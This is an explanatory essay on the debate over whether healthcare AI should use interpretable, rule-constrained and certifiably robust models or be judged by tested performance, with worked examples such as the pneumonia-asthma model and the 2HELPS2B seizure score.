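# Should Healthcare AI Move Toward Interpretable, Constrained Models with Verifiable Robustness?

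## Clinical AI models and what the proposal would change

A clinical AI model is a program that turns data about a patient into a risk estimate, a diagnosis, a marking on an image or a recommendation. Developers build most current models with machine learning, fitting the program to the records of past patients instead of writing its rules by hand. The resulting model may predict well but be impossible for anyone to understand, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Some want models used in patient care to be understandable and constrained by medical rules, with proof that small changes in their inputs will not change their outputs. Others would judge a model by its test results, regardless of how it works. A third group would accept a model that no one can understand if an external safeguard keeps it within checked limits.

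The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medical device may be sold in the United States, publishes a list of authorised devices that use AI. After the update of 4 September 2026, the list had 1,614 entries, with decisions up to 29 June, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs' guide, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Only 42 of those decisions date from 1995 to 2015, compared with 335 from 2025 alone. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) gives the same total, with 1,230 devices in radiology, 154 in cardiovascular medicine, 76 in neurology and small numbers in other specialties. The true number is probably higher. According to the page that hosts the list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA finds entries mainly by looking for AI terms in public summaries, and it does not claim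 to catch every device.

### Three kinds of model

The oldest kind of clinical AI model works on tables, with one row per patient and columns such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, Michael Brudno and his colleagues trained models on the records of 42,238 children to predict, from what a nurse knows at triage, which children would need one of six tests, such as a urine dipstick or a forearm X-ray. Staff could then order the test before a doctor sees the child. *From Research to Certification with Data-Driven Medical Decision Support Systems* (Santos-Rodriguez, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) summarises a talk in which Brudno estimated that this would streamline 22.3% of visits and bring results forward by an average of 165 minutes for each child affected. Children whom the models do not flag get ordinary care. Some software that works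 on tables is not on the FDA's list because, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explains, the agency does not count certain decision-support functions as devices.

Image-reading models mark or measure findings in a scan or photograph. They generally use neural networks, which pass the image through many layers of simple arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable weights. One example is qCT Lung, which the FDA has cleared to help physicians find lung nodules of 4 to 30 mm on chest CT scans. According to the company's release, *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), the software also describes each nodule's texture and calcification and measures its volume and diameter.

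Language models produce text. Two recent products, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, analyse a chest X-ray and draft preliminary findings for a radiologist to review. The FDA gave both its "breakthrough" designation in 2026, which speeds up development and review but does not permit sale (Mondaq). Mesko found no authorised device that uses generative AI or a large language model as of September 2026. The agency is still working out how it would assess such a device, and in August it requested comment on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026).

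### Opaque models, readable models and explanations

A *black box* is a model whose reasoning people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its workings are secret. The network that finds lung nodules is too complex. Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* attributes the difficulty to the model's structure, which has too many parameters and layers for anyone to trace how it reached a prediction. A sepsis score that adds up ten weighted inputs could be just as opaque to a hospital if the vendor keeps the weights as a trade secret. Publishing the weights would fix this, because any nurse could then follow the sum on paper, but it would not help with the network, since a person who had all of its weights still could not say why it marked a given spot.

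Many generative devices run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that one company trains and others build on. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports the FDA's concern that device makers often know little about such a model's training data or architecture, which makes it hard to trace an error to its source.

An *interpretable model* is one whose own calculation a person can read and check, such as a stroke score that a doctor adds up at the bedside. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) lists logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability), sets of rules, and small decision trees as the classical types. The *generalized additive model*, or GAM, is more flexible. It adds up one curve per input, so a clinician can look at a plot of how predicted risk changes with age and object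 to it. Some clinicians want to see the calculation. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) cites earlier interviews in which an intensive-care clinician "would want to know the equation to know what the weights are".

"Interpretable" also has a looser sense. Bakumenko and colleagues adopt a definition of interpretability as the degree to which a user can intuit the cause of a decision, and a good picture of what a network attended to might meet it. The dispute is about the stricter sense, in which what a person reads has to be the calculation itself.

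A *post hoc explanation* is a separate account that a second method produces after an opaque model has given its output. Examples include a heat map over a chest X-ray and a ranking that lists lactate and age as the main reasons for a patient's high sepsis score. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a single prediction. In *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, Bektaş and Gönen (2025) regard such explanations as useful approximations that can be inconsistent or misleading. Babic and colleagues, as reported by the trade outlet HealthExec, object more bluntly that the black box remains the basis of the decision, whatever explanation accompanies it.

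### Rules, shifts and proofs

A *constraint* is a rule the model must obey, for example that predicted survival never rises with cancer stage. That rule is a case of *monotonicity*, where an output only rises, or only falls, as one input rises and the others stay fixed.

Models also fail because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the patients, equipment or practices in the training data and those where the model is used. For example, a hospital may replace its CT scanner with one that produces slightly different images. The FDA awarded ECRI, a nonprofit that tests medical devices, a contract to track AI devices in US hospitals because a device that does well before sale can behave differently across hospitals, patient groups and ways of working (ECRI, 2026).

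Unlike a distribution shift, which is unintentional, an *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to change the model's output. For example, someone could adjust the pixels in a CT scan so faintly that a radiologist wouldn't notice the change, but the software would no longer report a nodule.

A *robustness certificate* is a proof, or a statistical guarantee that holds with high probability, that an output stays the same for every input change within a stated size. For the CT scan, it might establish that the software's answer will not change if no pixel's brightness moves by more than 1%. The *certified radius* is the size of change up to which the guarantee holds. The *specification* is the exact statement that the certificate guarantees. The certificate covers only that statement, so one about pixel brightness gives no assurance about a patient who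 moved during the scan.

### How people measure a model's performance

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 patients, 100 have sepsis. Two models sort all the patients into the same three groups but differ in the risk they assign to each group.

| Group | Patients | With sepsis | Without sepsis | Observed frequency | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
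| Middle | 400 | 40 | 360 | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Low | 500 | 10 | 490 | 2% | 2% | 15% |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom an alarm flags, and *specificity* is the share of patients without it whom the alarm does not flag. If the hospital sounds the alarm only for the high group, it flags 50 of the 100 sepsis patients and does not flag 850 of the other 900, so sensitivity is 50% and specificity is 94%. If the hospital lowers the threshold to include the middle group, sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity falls to 54%, with no change to the models.

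*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on any one threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 90,000 such pairs in the table, the patient with sepsis has the higher predicted risk in 62,100 and the two patients tie in 21,800, so the AUROC is (62,100 + 10,900) / 90,000, or 0.81.

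Both models have an AUROC of 0.81 because they rank the patients in the same order. They differ in *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Model A's probabilities match what happened, while model B's imply 325 cases of sepsis when there were 100. A doctor who treats everyone above a 30% risk would treat 100 patients using model A and 500 using model B. Bakumenko and colleagues therefore ask for accurate probabilities as well as a high AUROC, and note that developers can often fix calibration by remapping a model's outputs, without retraining it.

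The Toronto triage models had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.99, which is high, but AUROC does not measure calibration. Brudno also reported that between 77% and 94% of flagged children needed the test. The same figure for the stricter alarm in the table is 50%. Computing these numbers requires no knowledge of how a model works.

### Interpretable, constrained and certified are separate properties

Writers on medical AI often ask for transparency and robustness together. A model can be interpretable, constrained, or verifiably robust without having the other two properties.

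Anyone can read a sepsis decision tree small enough to fit on a card, but being readable doesn't make it robust or medically sensible. If the tree sends patients with a blood lactate above 2.0 down the high-risk branch, readings of 1.9 and 2.1 give different answers, even though they could come from the same patient an hour apart. No useful robustness certificate is therefore available near the cutoff. Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research, whose talk Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues also summarise, reported that readable models of medical data have exposed faults in every dataset he and others examined, including the effects of treatment. If doctors treat the sickest patients most aggressively and more of them survive, a model can learn to associate a dangerous sign with lower risk. A readable model exposes this fault, but someone still has to correct it.

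A constrained model is not necessarily interpretable or robust. Developers can build a neural network for cancer patients so that predicted survival never rises as the cancer's stage increases, but the network can still have thousands of weights that no one can interpret. The constraint applies only to stage, so a trivial change in a blood count might still change the prediction substantially.

A nodule detector with a pixel-brightness certificate may be neither interpretable nor constrained. The certificate can also apply to a wrong answer. If the network misses a nodule, the proof guarantees that it will still miss the nodule after any change in pixel brightness within the certified radius, and software that called every scan clear would be stable at any radius. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test cases that are both classified correctly and certified at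 a given radius.

Some models are interpretable, constrained and verifiably robust. For example, in a short points score where points only go up with severity, anyone can work out how far an input can change before the total crosses a threshold. But developers have to secure each property separately. Bakumenko and colleagues put interpretability under one design principle and calibration, uncertainty and robustness under another. They add that clinicians tend to blur the two, treating a confidence score as a sort of explanation.

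### The proposal and the positions on it

The proposal makes three claims, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others.

1. Developers should prefer readable models. Bektaş and Gönen want interpretability to be a design criterion from the start, a view whose best-known statement is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's paper of 2019. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* recommends classical readable models as the primary choice in high-stakes settings, but advises against them where inputs interact in complicated ways, because they may oversimplify.
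2. Models should obey medical rules. Caruana's version is to let clinicians edit a readable model directly when it has learned a pattern that would put patients at risk.
3. Developers should supply proofs of stability. *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (2025) calls benchmark tests on fixed datasets dangerously insufficient and asks for formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a model keeps to stated safety constraints.

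Adopting all three would be a considerable change. By Mesko's count, 1,553 of the 1,614 devices on the FDA's list came through the 510(k) route. On this route, a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, which may itself be a black box.

The burden would also fall unevenly. Caruana says that readable models now match opaque ones, but he limits this claim to tabular data. Radiology accounts for 76% of the list, so a preference for readable models would most burden products that his claim does not cover. For language models, robustness is hard even to specify. Mondaq notes that they take open-ended inputs and can give different outputs for similar ones. Proving that an output stays the same is hard when the output is a paragraph whose wording may change harmlessly.

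There are three positions on these claims. Supporters of the proposal believe that readable, rule-bound and provably stable models should be the norm in patient care. The second position, which Grote (2023) calls "reliabilism" in *The Allure of Simplicity*, is that accuracy matters more than explainability, and that models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. The third is that an opaque model is acceptable as long as an independent check keeps its behaviour within explicit limits.

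Reliabilism depends on tests that mostly do not exist yet. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of those devices to a registered prospective trial, and found that only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. The independent check also has a weakness. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (2026) describes a monitor that compares a system's behaviour on the ward with the written plan of care and attaches a statistical confidence to each warning. That confidence depends, roughly, on new readings resembling the ones used to set up the monitor. According to the paper itself, patients' vital signs routinely break this assumption around clinical events, when staff would most need the warning.

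## The case for interpretable clinical models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; final version 2019) set out the argument that supporters of interpretable clinical models still rely on. Rudin claims that a post hoc explanation cannot match an opaque model on every input, that errors in opaque models are hard to find, and that an equally accurate interpretable model often exists. If all three claims are right, a hospital that buys a black box with an explanation attached takes on a risk for little benefit.

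### Explanations cannot match the model everywhere

If a simpler model reproduced a black box's output for every possible patient, the hospital could discard the black box and use the simpler, interpretable model instead. So if the black box is needed, any simpler model used to explain it must be wrong for some patients. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one patient in ten, and the doctor has no way of knowing which ones.

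Even an explanation that matches a model's outputs can give the wrong reasons for them. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear formula to its outputs, found that the formula depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race. It seems to be nonlinear, and age and criminal history are both correlated with race, so the journalists' formula could fit the scores well without describing how COMPAS computes them. Similarly, an explanation of a sepsis model could attribute a high score to the patient's ward when the model's inputs included the drugs that ward tends to prescribe but not the ward itself.

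Heat maps have a different problem. They leave out most of what a doctor would want to know. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph whose heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the network's output, but not how the network used it. On a chest X-ray, a bright patch over the lower lung might mean that the network detected either pneumonia or a drain from earlier treatment.

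A model's explanations can also change while its accuracy stays the same. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Brunet and colleagues that models with nearly identical accuracy can produce contradictory explanations, with the same input raising the prediction in one and lowering it in the other. A vendor could therefore retrain a model and reverse the reasons doctors see without seeing any change in its test results.

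Rudin's logical argument rules out an explanation that is right for every patient, but a doctor only needs one that is right for the patient being treated. How often explanations fail at this has to be measured.

### Errors in opaque models are hard to find

Rudin's medical example comes from Zech and colleagues, who trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They noticed that the network was picking up the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of X-ray machine. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word would help a network predict disease without analyzing the lungs.

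This example is weaker evidence for Rudin's position than it first appears. Zech's team found the fault, and Rudin herself writes that even a post hoc explanation would have revealed it. The example is a reason not to use networks that nobody has examined, but it doesn't show that an interpretable model was the only remedy.

Her points about everyday use are more persuasive. COMPAS requires more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. A nurse can recheck six inputs but is unlikely to recheck 130. Opacity also makes it hard to account for facts that aren't in the database. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it properly. Similarly, a doctor whose feverish patient has just returned from a malaria region needs to know whether the risk score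 already includes travel. Finally, adding an explanatory model to a flawed black box gives the hospital two models to troubleshoot.

### Why an accurate interpretable model often exists

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim is mainly about structured data, where each column has a natural meaning. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and then correcting the data improved performance significantly, and the most accurate models at the end were sparse. A later section covers how well her claim holds across clinical datasets.

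Her theoretical argument concerns the *Rashomon set*, the collection of models that fit the same data about equally well. The name refers to a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event, and the statistician Leo Breiman applied it to models. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives the usual definition:

R(ε) = { f in F : obj(f) ≤ obj(f̂) + ε }

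Here F is the family of models being considered, obj(f) is a model's average error on the training data plus a penalty for complexity, and f̂ is the model with the lowest obj(f). The tolerance ε typically corresponds to a 1–3% drop in accuracy.

A large Rashomon set, the set of good models, should contain a simple model. Each possible model can be represented as a point in space, with models that make similar predictions close together. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) assumes that every complex model has a simple model within some small distance δ. If the region of good models is wide enough to hold a ball of radius δ, that ball must contain a simple model, which is therefore also good. If four such balls fit without overlapping, the region contains at least four simple models.

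Medical data should often produce a large Rashomon set, meaning many different models that predict about equally well. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes large Rashomon sets to noise in the world. Two patients with identical charts may have different outcomes, so no model can predict perfectly and many imperfect ones perform similarly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests a simple check, which is to run several different kinds of algorithm on the data. If they perform about equally well, the set is probably large.

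None of this guarantees that a usable model exists for a particular task. Rudin writes only that a large set "probably" contains interpretable models. The argument assumes that a simple model lies close to every complex one, which is plausible for a table of laboratory results but much less so for the raw pixels of a scan. "Simple" here means belonging to a smaller class of functions, so a clinician might still find a simple model unreadable or medically absurd. The tolerated loss of accuracy matters too, since a drop of one percentage point means 100 more errors in every 10,000 patients. Even if a usable model exists, it may be hard to find, because searching for the best small model is computationally hard.

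Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs as well. Following that rule means looking for such a model first. Her milder alternative is to require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

The best-known medical example predates Rudin's paper. In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

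The project also tried a method that learns readable rules. It was less accurate than the networks, and one rule it learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

The rule accurately described the data. Doctors usually sent patients with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. But the project was meant to decide whom to admit. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent asthma patients home, even though their low death rate depended on intensive care.

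The researchers were certain that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed it, for example by removing the asthma column or retraining without those patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing a single weight.

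### How the additive model exposed the problem

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, 46 inputs and a death rate of 10.86%. They used a GAM with pairwise terms, known as a GA2M. If p is the probability of death, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left-hand side is the *log-odds*, which expresses a probability in a form that lets contributions be added. The constant β₀ sets the baseline. Each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of inputs, which a clinician can view as a heat map. This heat map is part of the model's own calculation, unlike the post hoc maps that Rudin criticises. The algorithm fits the single curves first, then looks for pairs that explain some of the remaining error. For pneumonia, it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, giving 56 terms.

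A clinician can follow a prediction by hand. A baseline risk of about 10% corresponds to log-odds of −2.2. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the other terms contribute nothing, the total is at least −0.85, which corresponds to a risk of at least 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or about 30%.

The asthma term showed the same pattern as in the 1990s, but this time anyone could see it in a plot. Caruana and colleagues say an expert can fix it by deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deletion is straightforward because training makes every term average zero across the patients, so removing one doesn't shift the overall average. Deletion is harder in a neural network, where the effect of asthma is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes.

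In the plots, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) adds that the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern, but nobody knew because the rule-based method hadn't produced a rule about it. The heart-rate curve was strange because the data recorded 91% of patients as having a heart rate of zero, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

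The researchers compared the additive models with other methods on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUROC, pneumonia deaths | AUROC, 30-day readmission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

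The GA2M performed essentially as well as the opaque methods here. However, the table has no neural network, and the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 came from a different dataset. On the data in the table, the old networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put them roughly level with the GA2M. The readmission model is also interpretable only in a loose sense, since it has more than 4,000 terms. Nobody will read them all, but a doctor can sort them by their contribution to a patient's risk and read the first few.

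These AUROCs can't reveal the asthma problem because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. A model therefore scored better if it predicted a low risk for asthma patients. Deleting the asthma term would make the model safer for admission decisions but would probably lower its measured accuracy. Caruana (2022) said in a talk that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. For supporters of interpretable models, the most important lesson of the case is that testing on past records can reward a dangerous pattern, and that someone who can read the model has a chance of noticing it.

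### Point scores and a worked patient

A point score is simpler still. It assigns a few whole-number points to a few findings, and the total corresponds to a risk. Doctors have long built such scores by hand, or by rounding off the weights of a logistic regression, which can make them less accurate. An algorithm called RiskSLIM instead searches directly for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that minimise the prediction error plus a penalty for every finding the score includes.

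In *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (2017), Struck, Ustun and colleagues, including Rudin, used RiskSLIM to build 2HELPS2B, a score that estimates the risk of seizures in acutely ill patients whose brain activity is monitored by electroencephalography (EEG). Many of these seizures have no outward signs. The data covered 5,427 recordings from three hospitals.

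A hypothetical patient is unconscious after a head injury and has had a seizure in the past. The EEG shows sharp discharges repeating on one side of the brain about once a second, and occasional isolated spikes elsewhere.

| Finding | Points available | This patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 | 0 |
| Certain one-sided patterns, or independent periodic discharges on both sides | 1 | 1 |
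| Any previous seizure | 1 | 1 |
| Sporadic epileptiform discharges (isolated spikes) | 1 | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 | 0 |
| "Plus" features (extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern) | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 3 |

A total of 3 means a 50% risk. The published risks for totals of 0 to 5 are 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%, and they follow a simple rule: the log-odds equal the total minus 3. The score is therefore a GAM in which each curve is a single step. The effect of each finding is also easy to see. If the record of a previous seizure turned out to be a mistake, the total would fall to 2 and the risk to 27%, while if brief rhythmic discharges appeared overnight, the total would rise to 5 and the risk to 88%.

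The RiskSLIM score had an AUROC of 0.819. A logistic regression without rounding or a limit on inputs used 21 variables and reached 0.837, so simplifying the model lowered the AUROC by 0.018. When Struck and colleagues held conventional logistic regression to the same limits as RiskSLIM, its AUROC was about the same, at 0.821, but its calibration was much worse, with an average error of 8.9% compared with 2.7% for RiskSLIM.

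A score can do well on the data that produced it and fail elsewhere, so the follow-up study matters more. *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) tested it on the records of 2,111 new patients at six centres. The AUROC was 0.804 and the calibration error was 4.0%, within the study's preset 5% limit for reliable clinical use. Of the patients who scored 3, like the one above, 55% had seizures. For patients who have no seizure in the first hour, the study recommends one hour of monitoring in total if the score is 0, 12 hours if it is 1, and at least 24 hours if it is 2 or more.

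Hospitals have begun to act on the score. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (2025) describes a project at the University of Texas Medical Branch to shorten monitoring for low-risk patients, which it defined as those scoring 2 or below. A score of 2 means a 27% risk by the published figures, and the 2020 study put it in the high-risk group. The project may have had good reasons for its choice, but any neurologist can see the disagreement and question it without access to the software.

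One easily overlooked limitation is that a trained reviewer has to find the discharges in the EEG before anyone can add up the points. The score is readable partly because a person has already done this hard perceptual work.

### Extending the case beyond short scores

To automate that perceptual work, researchers have tried to make neural networks partly interpretable. Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a new image with *prototypes*, which are typical parts of training images, and then add up the weighted similarities to classify it. She reports that they are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. Guo (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Medical Applications*, presents a related case-based model for intensive-care EEG and reports that it performs at an expert level. A doctor can see which past cases these models used and how much each counted.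 But the network also learns its own measure of similarity, so the doctor can't check the whole calculation and may not be able to tell why the network rates two images as alike.

Bektaş and Gönen make interpretability one of four requirements that medical models should meet by design. Models should also be shareable, so that institutions can exchange knowledge despite privacy rules, and reproducible, so that others can validate the results independently. The fourth requirement is accountability, which covers external validation, checks for bias and honest statements of uncertainty. They argue that interpretability supports the other three because outsiders can more easily audit a model they can read.

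They also concede that simple scores may be too inaccurate for complex data such as gene expression. One of their alternatives is to group genes by biological pathway and learn a weight for each group. In one study of tumour volume, such a model was at least as accurate as methods such as random forests and used far fewer inputs. A biologist can see from the weights which pathways the model relies on, but not how any particular gene changes the prediction. This looser kind of interpretability is useful for research, but it is much weaker than the kind that allowed experts to find and fix the asthma term.

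### Readers may mistake associations for causes

A clear plot is easy to read as causal. If the curve for asthma slopes down, someone may conclude that asthma protects against pneumonia. A doctor would probably question such an odd conclusion. A false pattern that agrees with medical intuition is more dangerous because doctors are less likely to question it.

Caruana and colleagues built a model in which the risk of death jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. They suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in insurance or activity, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. They also say that either jump could reflect overfitting or an unmeasured variable. The curves also depend on the other inputs, so adding or removing a column and retraining would change some of them. If many models fit the data equally well (a Rashomon set), a readable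 one gives only one of several possible accounts of the patients, and its readability is not evidence that the account is true.

Medicine already has readable formulas that people trust too easily. In *Stop comparing spells*, Mangalam and Kiyono (2026) discuss the QT interval, a measurement from a heart tracing that doctors use to judge the risk of dangerous rhythms. The interval shortens as the heart speeds up, so the machine corrects for heart rate. Bazett's formula divides the interval by the square root of the time between beats. Any medical student could follow it, but it overcorrects at high heart rates and undercorrects at low ones. Other formulas give different answers, sometimes different enough to change whether a patient gets a drug, and the doctor may not know which formula the machine uses. Mangalam and Kiyono therefore distinguish interpretability from "mechanistic validity",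 which is whether a model captures a real biological process.

Supporters can fairly reply that opaque models learn from the same associations without showing them. Readers might misunderstand the asthma curve, but they can't object to it unless they see it. This reply favors interpretable models over opaque ones, provided that clinicians notice such faults in practice. A later section examines experiments that tested whether they do.

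The asthma example is less convincing as a defence of editing models. When an expert redraws the asthma curve so that it slopes upwards, someone has to decide how steep it should be. The slope can't be determined from the records, because they contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care. The new curve is a medical judgement, but it looks the same on screen as the curves that came from data. Unless the developers label it, the next doctor to read the model will assume it came from the data too.

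## The case for judging clinical AI by tested performance

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued from cases like these that medicine should judge an AI model as it judges a drug, by testing whether it works. On this view, requiring every clinical model to be explainable or interpretable would do more harm than good.

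### Medicine often works without explanations

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. An engineer's explanation of why a bridge will stand is good evidence that it will, because engineers know nearly all the relevant causes. Medical theory is much less complete. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach phase III trials fail there, even though researchers had theories about why they should work.

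Some of these theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people were developing cancer and dying more often than the control group. London concludes that a plausible explanation is weaker evidence than a careful test. He thinks readable models carry the same danger, because doctors who can read a model are tempted to treat its associations as causes.

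He also points out that doctors' own reasoning is often opaque. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in a drug's trials, the doctor adjusts the treatment using judgement that nobody can inspect, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. Researchers can at least measure a model's errors on many cases and then improve the model.

London doesn't accept that the pneumonia model shows a need for interpretability. In his view, the low risk it predicted for asthma patients was an error only if the hospital wanted to know who would die without treatment. The hospital couldn't learn that from its records for any patient, because all the outcomes reflected the care patients had received. Correcting the asthma term therefore leaves the same problem in the other terms. The model was right as a forecast of who would die under standard care, and a hospital could use it to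 find patients who need more than standard care. London recommends specifying the decision a model is for, testing it on that decision and restricting it to that use.

This diagnosis is good, but it doesn't explain how anyone would have discovered the problem. The researchers in the 1990s found it because one of their methods produced a readable rule. A trial that used the network to decide admissions might also have exposed the fault, but only after sending some asthma patients home.

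### Reliability as grounds for trust

*Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) supports a similar position with a theory of knowledge called *computational reliabilism*. It holds that a person is justified in believing a result if the process behind it gives correct results most of the time, even if the person can't follow the process. For example, a doctor can be justified in trusting a potassium reading without knowing how the laboratory's analyser works. Evidence of reliability can come from validation tests, checks that results hold up when conditions vary, the past record of similar methods and expert judgement.

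Durán and Jongsma claim only that a model's reliability justifies believing its results. If a reliable model estimates that a patient has a 30% chance of dying in surgery, the doctor has good reason to believe the figure, but whether to operate also depends on what the patient wants.

Reliability also depends on which cases one counts. A model that is right for 95% of all patients might be right for only 60% of those with a rare disease, and a doctor treating one of them needs the 60% figure. *The Allure of Simplicity* compares reliabilism, post hoc explanation and models designed to be interpretable, and favors the interpretable models.

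### Objections to explanations and objections to interpretable models

Many researchers on this side object mainly to post hoc explanations rather than to interpretable models. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that, for decisions about individual patients, current explanation methods are unlikely to make clinicians trust AI or show them how it reaches those decisions. A plausible heat map could falsely reassure a doctor about the patient being treated.

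Some evidence suggests that heat maps are imprecise. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a comparison on chest X-rays in which tools using heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere, and caution against requiring explainability.

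*Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) says that post hoc explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", a feeling that the model makes sense when they have learned little about how it works. Changing a few pixels in an image may also produce a quite different explanation. Explanations can obstruct the investigation of a mistake, because the investigator has to work back through approximations of the model instead of the model itself.

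Babic and colleagues also think that requiring explanations would reduce accuracy. Developers would have to avoid models too complex for a simpler one to approximate well, and complexity may be most useful for images and genetic sequences. But they say interpretable models are not their main target, and they accept that complex models may have no particular advantage on structured data with meaningful columns. They would give up some accuracy for an interpretable model in certain decisions, such as who gets dialysis when machines are limited, because fairness there requires that people know the rules in advance.

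Babic and colleagues largely agree with Rudin about post hoc explanations but draw a different conclusion. Rudin would replace the black box with an interpretable model wherever one performs as well, while Babic and colleagues would keep the black box, put less weight on explaining it and test it properly. Which approach is better for a given task depends on how accurate the interpretable model is, so their shared criticism can't settle the choice. London's objection is broader. He doubts that following a model's calculation is worth much when the calculation consists only of associations.

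*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* also disputes the criticism of explanations. It argues that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians understand how a black box behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions.

### The MASAI trial

Testing can replace explanation only if it measures more than accuracy on stored cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases, while physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. Babic and colleagues ask how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and London wants prospective trials that measure outcomes important to patients.

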